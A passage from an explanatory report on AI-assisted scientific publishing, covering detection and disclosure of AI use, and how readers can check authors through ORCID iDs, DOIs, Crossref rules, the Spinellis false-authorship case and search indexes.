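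Detection also misses a growing number of authors. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve" became rarer in arXiv abstracts soon after researchers identified it as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024. In the astronomy papers, marker words appeared in AI-assisted text at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026.

These methods examine only wording, which is their biggest limitation. If an agent devised and ran the flood study and the hydrologist then rewrote every sentence by hand, a detector might find no sign of AI. If the hydrologist did all the research and a chatbot polished the English, the detector might flag the whole paper. The estimates therefore show that AI-assisted writing is common and authors seldom disclose it, but they don't measure how much research AI systems did. They also cannot justify action against an individual author. Saad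 and Ting chose not to publish probabilities for individual papers because they had built their model to study the whole literature.

### Why authors stay silent

Many authors fear that disclosing AI use will count against them. *The Disclosure Tax*, an essay on the Washington University mathematics site, describes mathematicians who use AI daily and recommend it to colleagues, but hesitate to mention it in a paper because others might judge them. Some evidence supports this fear. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites research in which people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI, and saw known AI users as less competent. In real peer review, human reviewers gave lower ratings to weak papers that contained detectable AI text, but not to strong papers that did.

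Whether the disclosure itself hurts a manuscript is less clear. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* reports that no earlier study had tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. At the JAMA Network journals, manuscripts that editors rejected were more likely to include a disclosure than those they accepted or sent back for revision. The disclosure may have hurt the rejected manuscripts, or authors with weaker papers may have used AI more.

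Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, blames journals for not explaining how they treat disclosures of AI use. Authors may worry that editors will mark down a polished manuscript because AI helped with it, or one in awkward English because its authors didn't use AI. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* now requires a statement on AI use in every published paper, and its editors try to reassure authors that there should be no "penalty" for using AI (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*).

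Other authors may not realise they have anything to disclose. Many journals exempt grammar checks but not editing, and one chatbot session can include both. The requirement may also be hard to find. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, checked 50 leading economics journals and found that 34 had an AI policy only on their publisher's site.

Authors who don't disclose AI use run little risk. Perlis told MedPage Today that journals have to trust authors to be honest. An author who expects to be penalized for disclosing therefore has a reason to leave the statement out or play down what the AI did. telescoper (2026), in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, writes from experience as a journal editor that authors who do declare AI use understate it.

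After reading the 152 papers, De Bie wrote individually to each paper's authors, about 300 people in all, and politely asked them to add a disclosure statement or improve the one they had. By the time De Bie described the experiment, 33 replies had arrived. All the exchanges were pleasant, though AI had written some of the replies. Several authors promised to add a statement in their first revision, and an arXiv editor promised to look further into the matter. Some people refused to name the model they had used. Most authors had not replied, and those who promised a statement may not add one, but the replies suggest that some authors omit disclosure out of habit and can be persuaded to add it if asked politely.

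### Whether detailed disclosure should be mandatory

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences urgently need to require detailed disclosure of AI use. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, served on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers Kretschmer handled, at least 12 were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. Six were obviously bad. The others took more effort to detect, and one received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether AI-generated papers could get past human referees, and planned to train their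 system on the referees' comments.

SODA already required disclosure. Kretschmer thought the rule too vague to be useful, because authors who broke it were rarely disciplined and few of those who followed it gave enough detail to help a reviewer. This experience supports a more specific rule but also shows the limits of any rule, since people who submit papers they have not read may not describe their methods honestly either. A detailed form would at least make them state something that a committee could later show to be false, such as who had checked the proofs. Kretschmer expects disclosure to be only part of the solution.

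One objection to a universal requirement is that once nearly every paper includes the sentence "We used AI tools", it no longer helps a reviewer decide which papers need a closer look, and authors will paste it in without thinking. Goldsmith-Pinkham, who does not oppose disclosure, asks what decision it is supposed to help someone make. JAMA requires the tool's version and dates of use, which seem meant for reproducing the work, and a confirmation of responsibility, which serves a different purpose.

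The objection holds for yes-or-no statements but is much weaker against detailed ones. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, criticises yes-or-no statements for failing to separate minor language help from uses that shape a paper's structure or the interpretation of its data, and proposes disclosure in proportion to risk. Nearly every quantitative study uses statistical software, yet readers still want to know which analysis the researchers ran. Similarly, if two flood papers both involved an AI agent, readers would still want to know that a statistician had re-run the code for one and nobody had for the other.

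Saad and Ting argue that AI use is hard to treat as shameful when most of a field does it, and that journals should work on removing the stigma because the traces that detectors rely on are disappearing. A sensible rule would therefore let authors mention language correction briefly or leave it out, but require detail wherever AI contributed to the design, data, analysis, proofs or conclusions. For those parts, the most useful question on the disclosure form is what a person checked, because the answer will still differ between papers when every author uses AI.

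## Checking the person behind an ORCID iD

A disclosure statement can name a guarantor, but a reader who doesn't recognize the name may wonder whether the person exists. Many papers print an ORCID iD next to each author's name, and clicking it opens a public record of the author's jobs, grants and publications. The iD alone proves very little, because ORCID doesn't check the identity of people who register. The entries in the record can prove more, depending on who added them.

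### What ORCID checks at registration

To register, a person gives ORCID a first name, an email address and a password. A surname is optional, and registrants can skip the question about their employer. They must accept the terms of use and complete a reCAPTCHA test meant to keep out bots. Before they can edit the record by hand, they must confirm the email address. ORCID doesn't collect dates of birth, home addresses or passport numbers, and its database has no fields for them.

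A new iD therefore shows that somebody gave an email address and got past a test meant to stop automated sign-ups, but not that the name is real. ORCID deliberately keeps the requirements low. The meaning of "researcher" varies between fields and changes over time, so ORCID lets anyone in the research community who would find an iD useful have one. Students and independent scholars benefit most.

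ORCID's rules are stricter than its checks. Its *Terms of Use* allow people to register only for themselves, and only if they are adults. A record must be about the person who created it and must not misrepresent their identity. Registrants must add only true information and correct anything they later find was false. But ORCID accepts no obligation to enforce these terms and doesn't promise that the data are accurate. Since it never asks for a date of birth, even the age limit depends on registrants being honest.

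ORCID does not appear to have taken a public position on whether an AI system may have an iD. Its terms don't mention AI, but they describe a registry for "individual researchers". A developer who registered an agent would be creating a record about something other than themselves, which seems to break the existing rules. ORCID's staff also assume that authors are people. *How PIDs Demonstrate Identity* (Shillum, Petro and Demeranville, 2024) presents a scheme for verifying research that includes checking that "identified, human researchers" wrote it. ORCID's *Collaborative Insights* (2026) discusses AI mainly as a threat, because it helps paper mills, which sell fake papers, produce more of them.

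### What the check digit catches

The last character of an iD lets software catch typing errors. ORCID's fictitious example professor, Josiah Carberry, has the iD 0000-0002-1825-0097. To check it, start at 0, add the first digit and double the result, then do the same with each of the next 14 digits. The first seven digits are zeros, so the total stays at 0. The other eight give:

| Digit added | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
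|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total after doubling | 4 | 10 | 36 | 76 | 162 | 324 | 648 | 1,314 |

Dividing 1,314 by 11 leaves a remainder of 5, and (12 − 5) mod 11 = 7, which matches the last digit. When the result is 10, the last character is X, as the worksheet *Calculating the ORCID Checksum* explains.

If someone typed 1852 instead of 1825, the total would be 1,362 and the remainder 9. The last digit should then be 3, so a submission form could reject the iD. The calculation catches any single wrong digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits.

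A correct check digit doesn't show that an iD belongs to a real person. Josiah Carberry's iD passes the check, though he is a fictional professor. ORCID assigns the numbers at random and encodes no information about the holder. A number can even pass the check without belonging to any record. Baglioni, Manghi and colleagues (2021), in *We Can Make a Better Use of ORCID*, found an article that gave an author's iD as 0000-0001-2345-6754. The check calculation gives a total of 998, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11, so the last digit should be 4, as it is. But the number had no ORCID record at the time.

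### Typed and authenticated iDs

A paper can also display a real person's iD without that person knowing, because on some submission forms one author types in everyone's iDs. Other systems send authors to ORCID to log in and give permission, and ORCID then returns the iD to the journal, as ORCID's *Integration and API FAQ* describes. Unlike a typed iD, an authenticated iD shows that whoever controls the record agreed to the link, which makes it much harder to use another researcher's identity.

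Baglioni and colleagues measured how often iDs were wrong in the OpenAIRE Research Graph, a database that combines information from more than 96,000 scholarly sources. About 0.3% of the iDs attached to papers did not exist. Of the ORCID records with at least one publication, 0.5% had been linked to the wrong author at least once. Both figures are lower bounds. In one paper, an author had a co-author's iD, and another had the iD of someone who was not an author. At the time, the repositories Zenodo and Figshare accepted iDs typed in by hand, while arXiv made authors link their own accounts to ORCID. Baglioni and colleagues advise against trusting any iD from a service that doesn't validate it.

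Readers can't easily tell how a journal collected an iD. The metadata that publishers send to Crossref includes a label for authenticated iDs, but the label is unreliable. When Nick asked about it in *Authenticated-orcid*, a thread on Crossref's forum, Crossref replied that publishers set the label, that it defaults to "false", and that people should ignore it. Finez, in *Authenticated ORCID iDs not appearing in Crossref metadata*, reported that about 30% of a journal's authors had authenticated their iDs, yet Crossref showed none of them as authenticated. The label can also mark an iD as authenticated when it isn't. The sample code in *Authenticated*, a technical documentation page from the US National Library of Medicine, marks the iD of the fictitious Professor Carberry as authenticated.

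A more useful check is to look for the paper in the ORCID record. If a publisher added it there, the person who controls the record must have given permission.

### Who added each entry

Every entry in an ORCID record shows its source and date. The holder can add entries. With the holder's permission, so can ORCID's member organisations, such as universities, funders and publishers. ORCID's membership terms forbid members to add anything they know to be false. ORCID calls the entries from these organisations trust markers and identifies them with a green checkmark. ORCID's *Moving Upstream* explains that ORCID does not validate the entries itself, so a checkmark is only as reliable as the organisation that added the entry.

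Suppose the hydrologist's record lists a university post, a grant and three papers. If the hydrologist typed in the post, it is just a claim, but if the university added it, the university recognises this person as a member of staff. An invented author would have trouble getting that recognition. A grant added by a funder is also good evidence, because funders usually want to know whom they are paying.

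The papers are weaker evidence that the hydrologist exists. A publisher's checkmark confirms that the publisher released a paper under this iD, but it doesn't show that the author exists if the journal never checked. One job confirmed by a university is therefore stronger evidence than a long list of papers confirmed by publishers.

A record without checkmarks is not suspicious in itself. In June 2024 only 44% of active records had any, according to Shillum and colleagues. ORCID could match another 2.25 million active records to member organisations by email address, but nobody had yet connected them. Holders can also hide entries. A 16-year-old who publishes in a student journal cannot have an iD. If the record is empty, the reader can look for the author on their university's website and write to an address listed there rather than the one printed on the paper.

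### Documented misuse

The best-documented misuse is spam. The number of ORCID iDs doubled from about one million in November 2014 to two million in March 2016, but the University of Edinburgh's *ORCID is turning into the Yellow Pages* (2016) pointed out that some of the new registrants were law firms and taxi companies. Spammers create these records to put links to their businesses on a respected website, hoping to rise in search results. Baglioni and colleagues note that this mostly doesn't work, because ORCID tells search engines to ignore the links. They could not estimate how many records were fake.

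Baglioni and colleagues also found that some people had several iDs, often by accident, and that a few journals and research institutes had registered as if they were people. Duplicates affected at least about 0.1% of records with publications, and organisations accounted for far fewer. The researchers don't count pseudonyms as misuse, because they think authors have a right to choose how they identify themselves. A record under an unfamiliar name may therefore belong to a real researcher with a good reason for using it.

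Other problems arise because ORCID requires so little information about a name. Baglioni and colleagues cite a 2020 article by Jaime Teixeira da Silva whose title mentions "57 academics named 'Beatriz'". *Open Researcher and Contributor IDs (ORCIDs) with the name ‘ORCID’* (2025), a study in the *Journal of Information Science*, concerns records whose holder is apparently called "ORCID", and its subtitle describes them as a risk to the registry's integrity. A reader cannot use such a record to find out whom to contact, even if a real researcher created it by filling in the form carelessly.

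Despite these weaknesses, publishers would probably be worse off without iDs, because an iD lets an editor connect a person's papers even when it doesn't prove who the person is. The Scholarly Kitchen's *How Identifiers Can Help Publishers Do a Better Job* (2024) argues that patchy adoption makes it hard for publishers to notice when an author has had papers retracted elsewhere. Simon Porter and Leslie McIntosh, in a study of paper mills that Shillum and colleagues quote, also want authors to link their iDs when they submit.

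### How ORCID deals with false records

ORCID uses a machine-learning system to find obvious spam, and takes spam and disputed records out of use until someone corrects or withdraws them. Anyone can report a false record, including an editor or reader who has no iD. In its dispute procedures, ORCID asks them to contact the record's holder first. If that fails, they can tell ORCID's help desk precisely what is wrong and provide evidence.

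ORCID's help desk can pass the case to an ombudsperson if it involves invented research activity, registration under a false name or a claim to someone else's record. The record holder then has 30 days to correct the entry, show that it is accurate or raise a genuine question about identity. If they don't respond, ORCID disables the record and marks it as disputed. ORCID can also disable a disputed record immediately, and the holder can then appeal.

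This procedure works fairly well against an invented author, because whoever created the record must either produce evidence or lose the use of it. It works less well for correcting details, because ORCID will fix formatting but won't itself correct a false statement. Disabling a record also doesn't change the papers that already display its iD, so a reader who finds a disputed record should tell the journal as well.

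### Stronger identity checks

A journal that wants more certainty can ask for other evidence, but the stronger checks exclude some genuine researchers or require more personal information.

| Check | What it can show | Whom it may exclude | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional email | An institution gave the person an account | Independent researchers, and people who have left their institutions | Low |
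| STM identity framework | Organisations the journal trusts recognise the person | People with few links to such organisations | Fairly low, since researchers often publish this information |
| arXiv endorsement | An established author supports the person, or the person has an institutional address and earlier arXiv papers | Newcomers without contacts in the field | Low |
| Identity document | The person's legal name, date of birth and appearance | People without suitable documents, and some who need a pseudonym | High |
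| Proof of personhood | A unique human being registered | People who cannot reach a scanner or don't want to use one | High if it uses biometrics |

An institutional email address is easy to check and gives the editor an institution to contact about the author. But universities also give addresses to students and visitors, so having one doesn't show that the author is an experienced researcher.

STM, the publishers' association, set up a group in late 2023 to examine identity in publishing. According to a LibLynx post by a member of the group, its first report came out in October 2024 and its proposed Researcher Identity Verification Framework in March 2025. In a passage that ORCID quotes, the framework recommends that publishing platforms use ORCID to gain confidence in a person's identity, then add what they have verified to that person's record. This saves researchers from proving the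 same thing to every journal, but it can also spread mistakes, because one journal may rely on another's poor check. Editors should therefore look at which organisation confirmed an entry before counting the checkmarks.

JMIR Publications describes a related project, opensci.id, a registry that would link researchers to their affiliations and work. Journals could look more closely at papers whose authors don't match its records. A doctoral student publishing a first paper might well not match, so journals should ask the author about a mismatch rather than reject the paper because of it.

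arXiv relies partly on personal recommendation. Its endorsement system is for people submitting to a subject area for the first time. Before January 2026, an address at a recognised institution could be enough. Under the revised rules, a new submitter needs both an institutional address and an earlier arXiv paper in the area, or a personal endorsement from an established author there. An endorser doesn't have to check that the paper is correct, and an independent researcher who knows nobody in the field may struggle to find one. arXiv's rules on *Identity and Affiliation* also allow each person only one account, and misrepresenting an identity can lead to immediate and permanent suspension.

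Identity documents are better evidence of who someone is, but Shillum and colleagues oppose using them. They say a passport or similar document is useful if you want to sue a researcher "but not for much else", that asking for one is intrusive, and that journals could not apply the rule consistently across countries. They prefer evidence of a research career, such as confirmed posts, grants and publications. For most papers they are right, since a passport doesn't show whether its owner has expertise in the subject. However, they dismiss the legal use too quickly, because a journal that knows an author's legal name can report misconduct to the right institution. A reasonable compromise would be to offer a document check to authors who have no other evidence, and to delete the copy afterwards.

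Proof of personhood is meant to show that an online account belongs to a unique human being. The best-known system, World ID, comes from a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to Briefly's *World ID wants you to put a cryptographically unique human identity*, the company says nearly 18 million people have verified themselves at almost 1,000 scanning devices. Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* notes that regulators have often objected to how the company collects iris scans. The same article describes an alternative from the technologist Phil Windley, who wants governments to provide the underlying digital identity while universities and employers keep issuing credentials.

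World ID would make it harder to invent a hundred authors, because each would need a different person. But it is designed to show that someone is human without revealing who they are, so it would not help an engineer with a question about river gauges find someone who knows about the study.

None of these checks shows that an author did the work or can explain it. An editor who has doubts about an AI-generated paper could test this more directly with a short video call about how the authors chose and checked the data. Even a convincing call is not proof, but the editor would quickly notice if a guarantor had never read the paper.

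### A separate identifier for AI

Monperrus and colleagues created a Google Scholar profile for the invented author of their AI-written papers. They propose reserving ORCID iDs for humans, strengthening ORCID's authentication to keep out fake people, and perhaps creating an "AI Author ID" for AI systems. Their own paper labels each of them "Human" next to an ORCID iD, but readers can't confirm that label through ORCID's current checks.

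ORCID's terms already come close to the first part of the proposal. Enforcement is difficult because any check strong enough to keep out invented people would also keep out some real ones. ORCID could reduce this problem by keeping registration open and giving people an optional way to show that they are human. Editors could then ask for more evidence from anyone who hasn't done so. But a human-only iD would not show who produced a paper, because a person with a genuine iD can put their name on a study that an AI agent carried out, even if they haven't read it.

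An identifier for AI systems could serve a different purpose, helping researchers find the studies affected by a faulty system. A version number in a disclosure statement would also help with this, but an identifier would be easier to search for. The identifier would have to point to an exact version of the system and preferably to its settings. It would also have to be easy for honest researchers to use, because people who hide their use of AI would leave it out.

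The word "author" is the weakest part of the proposal. An AI Author ID in the byline would cause the same confusion as an AI system's name, and readers might also assume that someone had checked the system's right to be listed there. Publishers could avoid this by recording the identifier in a separate field for tools and requiring the ORCID iD of a human guarantor alongside it. World has suggested something similar for websites, where an AI agent would present a token showing that a human is behind it. For a scientific paper, the link would need to identify that human, at least to the publisher.

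## Checking what stands behind a DOI

A paper's DOI leads to a record of the organisation that registered it, so a reader who cannot reach the authors can ask that organisation instead. The DOI doesn't show that anyone reviewed the paper, or even that its authors exist.

### How a journal article gets its DOI

Journals mostly register their articles through Crossref. According to Crossref's *Become a member*, any organisation that produces professional or scholarly material can join, including universities, funders and museums. It must accept the membership terms and may have to pay an annual fee, though more than half of the members joined through a sponsor and pay Crossref no membership fee. Crossref then gives the member a prefix, a number that begins every DOI the member creates. In the DOI 10.59613/global.v1i3.42, for example, the prefix is 10.59613 and the publisher chose the rest.

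When the publisher puts an article online, it sends Crossref the metadata and the address of the article's web page. The DOI link takes readers to that page, and the publisher must update the address if the page moves. Crossref shares the metadata freely, so other services can copy the authors' names from it.

A DOI record confirms that somebody published the item and identifies the organisation responsible for it and its metadata (Amdekar, 2026, *Share your feedback on the new Crossref Member Practices*). Crossref doesn't peer review the article or judge its quality, but its terms require the metadata to be accurate. If the record for the flood-forecasting paper named a nonexistent author, the DOI would still work, though the publisher would have broken its agreement with Crossref.

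### How an upload to a repository gets its DOI

A person can also get a DOI without a publisher. On Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, the hydrologist could open an account, upload the flood paper, type in the authors' names and receive a DOI registered through DataCite. IPBES, an international biodiversity body, tells its researchers that each upload automatically gets two DOIs, one for that version and one that always leads to the latest version, and that every upload can be traced to a registered user. That user need not be one of the named authors, though Zenodo holds both the user and the authors responsible for the contents.

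Zenodo doesn't assess whether a work is correct, and its *Terms of Use v1.3* state that hosting a work does not mean CERN endorses it. But *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* excludes work produced largely by generative AI without a verifiable connection to research by humans. *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* gives the example of a paper that someone produced by prompting a language model, with no further research. The policy also lists core ideas that came from an AI as a warning sign.

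If an agent had designed and run the flood study, Zenodo might therefore remove the paper even though the hydrologist had disclosed everything. Zenodo expects disclosure, but omitting it is not in itself a reason for removal. So the hydrologist has an incentive to disclose less, because a full disclosure could provide the evidence for removing the paper.

### Whether the record can hold an AI's name

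Crossref's technical guide *Contributors* defines a contributor as a person or an organisation. The only name it requires for a person is a surname, and someone with a single name puts it in that field. It recommends an ORCID iD but does not require one. The guide has no category for an AI system, but it describes no check that a surname belongs to a human. A publisher could enter "Claude" as a surname, much as Osmanovic Thunström entered "None" as GPT-3's surname on a journal's form.

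DataCite's rules for the equivalent field, *Creator*, are looser. The field accepts a personal or organisational name, and whoever registers the work need not specify which. An identifier for the creator is also optional.

Hajibayova (2025) argues for rethinking what "creator" means in metadata standards now that AI systems can generate content. For now, policies keep AI names out of the records, provided publishers and repositories follow them. Zenodo forbids listing AI tools as creators or contributors. But both agencies accept organisations as authors, so a publisher could register the unit distance paper under "OpenAI" without breaking any rule about the author field. Crossref's *Building better connections* describes plans to let publishers include AI disclosures in the metadata.

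### The article that Spinellis did not write

In *False authorship*, Spinellis (2025) investigated a journal that had used his name. In December 2023 the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* published "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age" as the work of Diomidis Spinellis of the Athens University of Economics and Business. The article had a valid DOI, but Spinellis had neither written nor submitted it. He learned of it when a colleague found it on Google Scholar and asked him to summarise it for an MBA newsletter.

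Spinellis thought the article was obviously AI-generated. It followed a formula, claimed empirical evidence that it didn't contain, and listed real references without citing any of them in the text. Turnitin, a commercial detector, gave it an AI score of 100%.

In September 2024 he downloaded the journal's entire website, which held 220 articles. Since the false article had no citations in its text, he wrote software to count the brackets that usually enclose citations and ranked the articles by that count. He then read the 53 articles with the fewest brackets and the ten with the most, looking for formulaic writing and for missing data, tables, figures and citations.

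At least 48 of the 53 appeared to be mostly AI-generated, and the other five showed signs of human involvement. All ten at the other end of the ranking seemed to be written by people. He also ran five of the 53 through Turnitin, which gave them scores of 82% to 100%. He did the same with about half of the ten, and all of those scored below 20%.

Spinellis picked the 48 articles most likely to be AI-generated and did not examine the 157 in the middle, so the 48 do not represent the whole journal. If he judged them correctly, at least 22% of the journal's articles were AI-generated. His method is slightly circular, since he selected articles for their lack of citations and then treated that lack as a sign of AI. The Turnitin scores support his judgement, but they cover only a few articles. Spinellis acknowledges that his classification was subjective and that he studied only one journal.

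He had better evidence that the journal had put false names on articles. Two supposed authors, Christodoulos Floudas and Georges Guiochon, had died years before their articles appeared. Other articles gave wrong email addresses or Gmail accounts for professors at well-known universities. One supposed author at Washington University in St. Louis had a Harvard email address. These professors all seemed to have tenure and so little reason to publish in the journal. He listed twelve institutions as their affiliations, including Berkeley and Penn State.

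The journal's first five articles were of this kind, and no more of them appeared after its first 52 articles. Spinellis therefore suspects that the publisher used the names to make a new journal look respectable. Wrong email addresses would have made it harder for readers to reach the real professors.

Other AI-generated articles probably named people who had agreed to be listed. Most of their email addresses worked, and many were from Indonesian universities. Spinellis thinks these authors wanted publications for their CVs, while the journal wanted its $500 fee. One author who replied to him suggested that the editors might publish finished articles first and then invite researchers to be their corresponding authors. A reader who wrote to such an author might get a prompt reply confirming the paper, but the author might be unable to explain anything in it.

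A few days after Spinellis discussed his case online and wrote to the other authors, the journal's website disappeared, along with the genuine articles. The site later returned without the article under his name. When he wrote his study, all the journal's DOIs were still registered, including the one for the false article, and a copy of that article remained on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers. Other researchers had cited at least eight of the journal's articles. A paper in Springer Nature conference proceedings cited one of the AI-generated ones.

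### What Spinellis would change

Spinellis recommends three changes to make false attribution harder:

- ORCID would issue iDs only to people whose identity a reliable service had confirmed.
- A publisher could link a paper's DOI to an author's ORCID iD only after that author had logged in to ORCID and authorised the link.
- Universities would confirm their researchers' affiliations through the Research Organization Registry (ROR), which gives institutions their own identifiers. They could do this with lists on their websites or digitally signed records.

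These requirements could apply to everyone, or publishers and registries could keep the current system and add a visible "verified provenance" label to records that meet them.

The second change comes closest to preventing what happened to Spinellis, but it would work only if readers expected every author to have a linked iD. Otherwise a dishonest journal could print his name and leave the iD out. The label seems better, since it would not shut anyone out and readers could treat an unlabelled name with more caution. It would also burden small journals less than one might expect, since many of them use OJS, free software that, according to Crossref's guide, can already ask every co-author for an authenticated iD.

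None of this would stop researchers from putting their own names on AI-generated articles. For that problem, Spinellis suggests examining raw data more closely, making peer review more transparent, and judging researchers by the content of their work instead of the number of their papers.

### Crossref's new rules for publishers

Crossref was already changing its rules when Spinellis's study came out. Its board voted in March 2025 to revise the membership terms, and the new terms took effect on 11 July. They require members to follow a set of Member Practices, which Crossref had not yet written at the time (Crossref, 2025). Crossref could previously end a membership for misrepresentation only if it was in the application. It can now also do so for misrepresentation in a member's continuing conduct and for misleading use or creation of DOIs. The board no longer automatically reviews each termination,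 though a member can ask it to.

In August 2026 Crossref published version 0.3 of the draft Member Practices, which is open for comment until 9 October. Several of the draft's rules would apply to a journal like the one Spinellis studied.

| Draft rule | How it would apply to that journal |
|---|---|
| Authors and editors must be real people who made a genuine contribution | The articles under dead researchers' names would break it. So would articles whose named authors had contributed nothing |
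| A publisher should retract a work if a supposed author credibly denies writing it, from an institutional email address | Spinellis could have used this rule, but somebody else would have to speak up for the dead |
| The DOI of a retracted or withdrawn work must lead to a page that explains its status, and the metadata must show the change | The journal could not simply delete the article |
| A publisher must not sell authorship | The rule would apply if editors charged researchers for a place on a finished article |
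| A publisher must not misrepresent its ownership or its peer review | A false claim of independent review would break it |

The draft also notes COPE's position that AI cannot be an author. Together with the rule about real people, this means a publisher should not register an AI system as an author. The draft doesn't specify a penalty for a venue that does so openly.

Crossref would pass a report about a false author to the publisher and expect the publisher to investigate, but would not settle the case itself. It would consider suspending or removing a publisher for systematic problems, compelling evidence of fraud, or a failure to improve after a warning. On Mastodon, Eve (2026), a scholar of academic publishing, called the draft "a bit pointless" because of this limit.

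That criticism is fair when a researcher finds one false article in an otherwise honest journal and gets no reply from the editor. It is less convincing when a journal repeatedly invents authorship, because the draft gives Crossref clear grounds to act. But somebody would first have to find the pattern, as Spinellis did by examining dozens of articles.

Eve also objected that the draft omits digital preservation, on which the persistence of DOIs depends. Crossref's membership terms address preservation separately, but they only require publishers to use their best efforts to have an outside archive preserve their articles.

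Crossref has removed dishonest members before. Retraction Watch (2024), a news site whose database of retractions Crossref owns, reported that Crossref had suspended a company for misrepresenting itself on its membership application. The company supplied DOIs to journals that it did not publish, and told Retraction Watch that it did not create, review or manage their content. Crossref revoked the company's membership in February 2025.

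A publisher that loses its Crossref membership can no longer register new DOIs, but Crossref may keep the existing records, so old links can still work. This is sensible for genuine articles that other researchers have cited, but it means a working DOI is not evidence that its publisher is still a member.

Crossref expected a board vote in November 2026 (*Building, refining and connecting*, 2026) and planned to publish the final Member Practices after it, in December. As of 5 December, the final version did not appear to be out. Members have had to follow the Member Practices since July 2025, but the detailed rules are still a draft and may change.

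### The cost to small publishers

Crossref could reduce false authorship by admitting only established publishers, but this would exclude many honest ones. Feeney (2026) reports in *Fee update* that Crossref has 25,000 member organisations. Half of the members are in Asia and 35% are universities or scholar-led publishers, according to Crossref's staff page *Amanda Bartell*. A university department with one journal may have nobody to investigate complaints full time, and a new journal cannot show a long record of good conduct.

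Crossref's *Member Practices Working Group*, which brings together research integrity specialists and people who investigate suspect papers, aims not to create barriers for publishers with little experience or money. In the draft, the group recognises that members make mistakes and that others may deceive them. It mainly asks publishers to answer concerns promptly and correct what is wrong. It expects a first response within weeks, which a small journal should be able to manage, and accepts that a full investigation may take much longer.

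This approach leaves more of the work to readers, because Crossref will usually act only after someone complains. It still seems better than a stricter entry test. A fraudulent publisher with money could hire someone to write a convincing application, while a genuine journal in a poor country might fail for lack of staff. Higher fees would have the same problem, since a publisher that charges authors $500 an article could afford them more easily than a journal that charges nothing.

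### Checking one DOI

Suppose an engineer wants to rely on a flood paper from an unfamiliar journal. The engineer can learn a good deal from its DOI in four steps:

1. **Find out who registered it.** Anyone can search Crossref's records for the DOI and see which publisher deposited the metadata. Spinellis looked up the prefix of the false article, which led him to a foundation in Lombok, Indonesia, and then found that the same publisher was behind eleven titles. The prefix alone can mislead, because a DOI keeps it when a journal moves to another publisher. If the DOI comes from DataCite, the record should show which repository holds the work. For a Zenodo upload, there may be no publisher to check, so the engineer can go straight to the third step.

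2. **Check that this publisher produces the journal.** The publisher in the record should match the one on the journal's own website. If it doesn't, the journal may have changed hands, or an outside company may have supplied its DOIs. Crossref's *Field or missing metadata report* describes public listings of each member's titles and the DOIs under them. The engineer should also compare the journal's ISSN, its eight-character serial number, with the one in the ISSN register, since fraudulent journals sometimes copy the name and design of a real one. A valid ISSN is not enough by itself. The journal that used Spinellis's name had one.

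3. **Ask the authors whether the work is theirs.** The engineer should find an author's address independently, as when checking an ORCID iD, because false articles often carry false addresses. It is better to ask how the authors chose the river gauges than only whether they wrote the paper, since someone who bought a place on the byline would probably answer yes to the second question. If the author denies writing it, the engineer should encourage them to contact the publisher from their institutional address. Silence proves little, because people change jobs and ignore email.

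4. **Look for corrections and retractions.** The engineer should read both the article's web page and its metadata, where publishers can link notices to the original paper. Crossref has also added Retraction Watch's data to its records, as Crossref (2025) reported after its annual meeting, so a search may find a retraction that the publisher never registered. A missing article with no explanation is a bad sign, but a website can also fail for innocent reasons. On Zenodo, the engineer should check whether a later version exists and note which version they used.

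If the record is wrong, the engineer should write to the publisher first and keep a copy of the page. If the publisher ignores the complaint, Crossref can take it up with them. *Metadata for research integrity* (Amdekar, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also explains how to report inconsistencies in Crossref and DataCite records. Crossref is more likely to act on a complaint that lists several false articles from the same publisher than on a complaint about one.

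## Checking authors and papers found through search indexes

A search index lists a paper with its title, authors and citation count. How the paper got into the index determines what the entry proves.

### How indexes admit papers

Google Scholar indexes works by crawling the web, without checking who wrote them or whether anyone reviewed them. Richardson (2024) notes in *Engineering the world’s highest cited cat, Larry* that it has even indexed school cafeteria menus. Its breadth is also useful, and a commenter on Richardson's post called Google Scholar about as good as it gets for tracking citations in the arts and humanities.

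The curators of Scopus, Web of Science and the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) mostly assess journals, not individual papers. Once they accept a journal, the index normally lists whatever the journal publishes.

| Index | How a paper gets in | What an entry shows |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Software finds a file or web page that looks like an academic paper | Something resembling a paper was online |
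| Scopus | A board of outside experts accepts the journal | The journal met the board's standards when the board last assessed it |
| Web of Science, journal collections | Editors at Clarivate, the company that runs it, accept the journal | The journal met Clarivate's standards when the editors last assessed it |
| DOAJ | An open-access journal applies, and DOAJ's editors accept it | The journal met DOAJ's published criteria, which include peer review |

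An entry in a selective index is better evidence about the journal than about the author. Scopus's software builds author profiles from bylines, so an invented author could get a profile if a journal in Scopus published their paper.

The name of the index may not be enough either. Preprints.org states on the cover page of Shelomi (2026), *A Scoping Review of the Published Claim*, that its preprints appear in Web of Science. This is compatible with the table, because Web of Science keeps preprints in a separate collection, but an author who says a paper is "in Web of Science" could mean an entry inside or outside that collection.

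A journal's standing can also change. Web of Science put the medical journal *Cureus* on hold over concerns about the quality of its articles. Retraction Watch counted 125 retractions at *Cureus* since Springer Nature bought it in December 2022, 77 of them for problems with authors, such as fake or unverified authorship.

### Project Rachel

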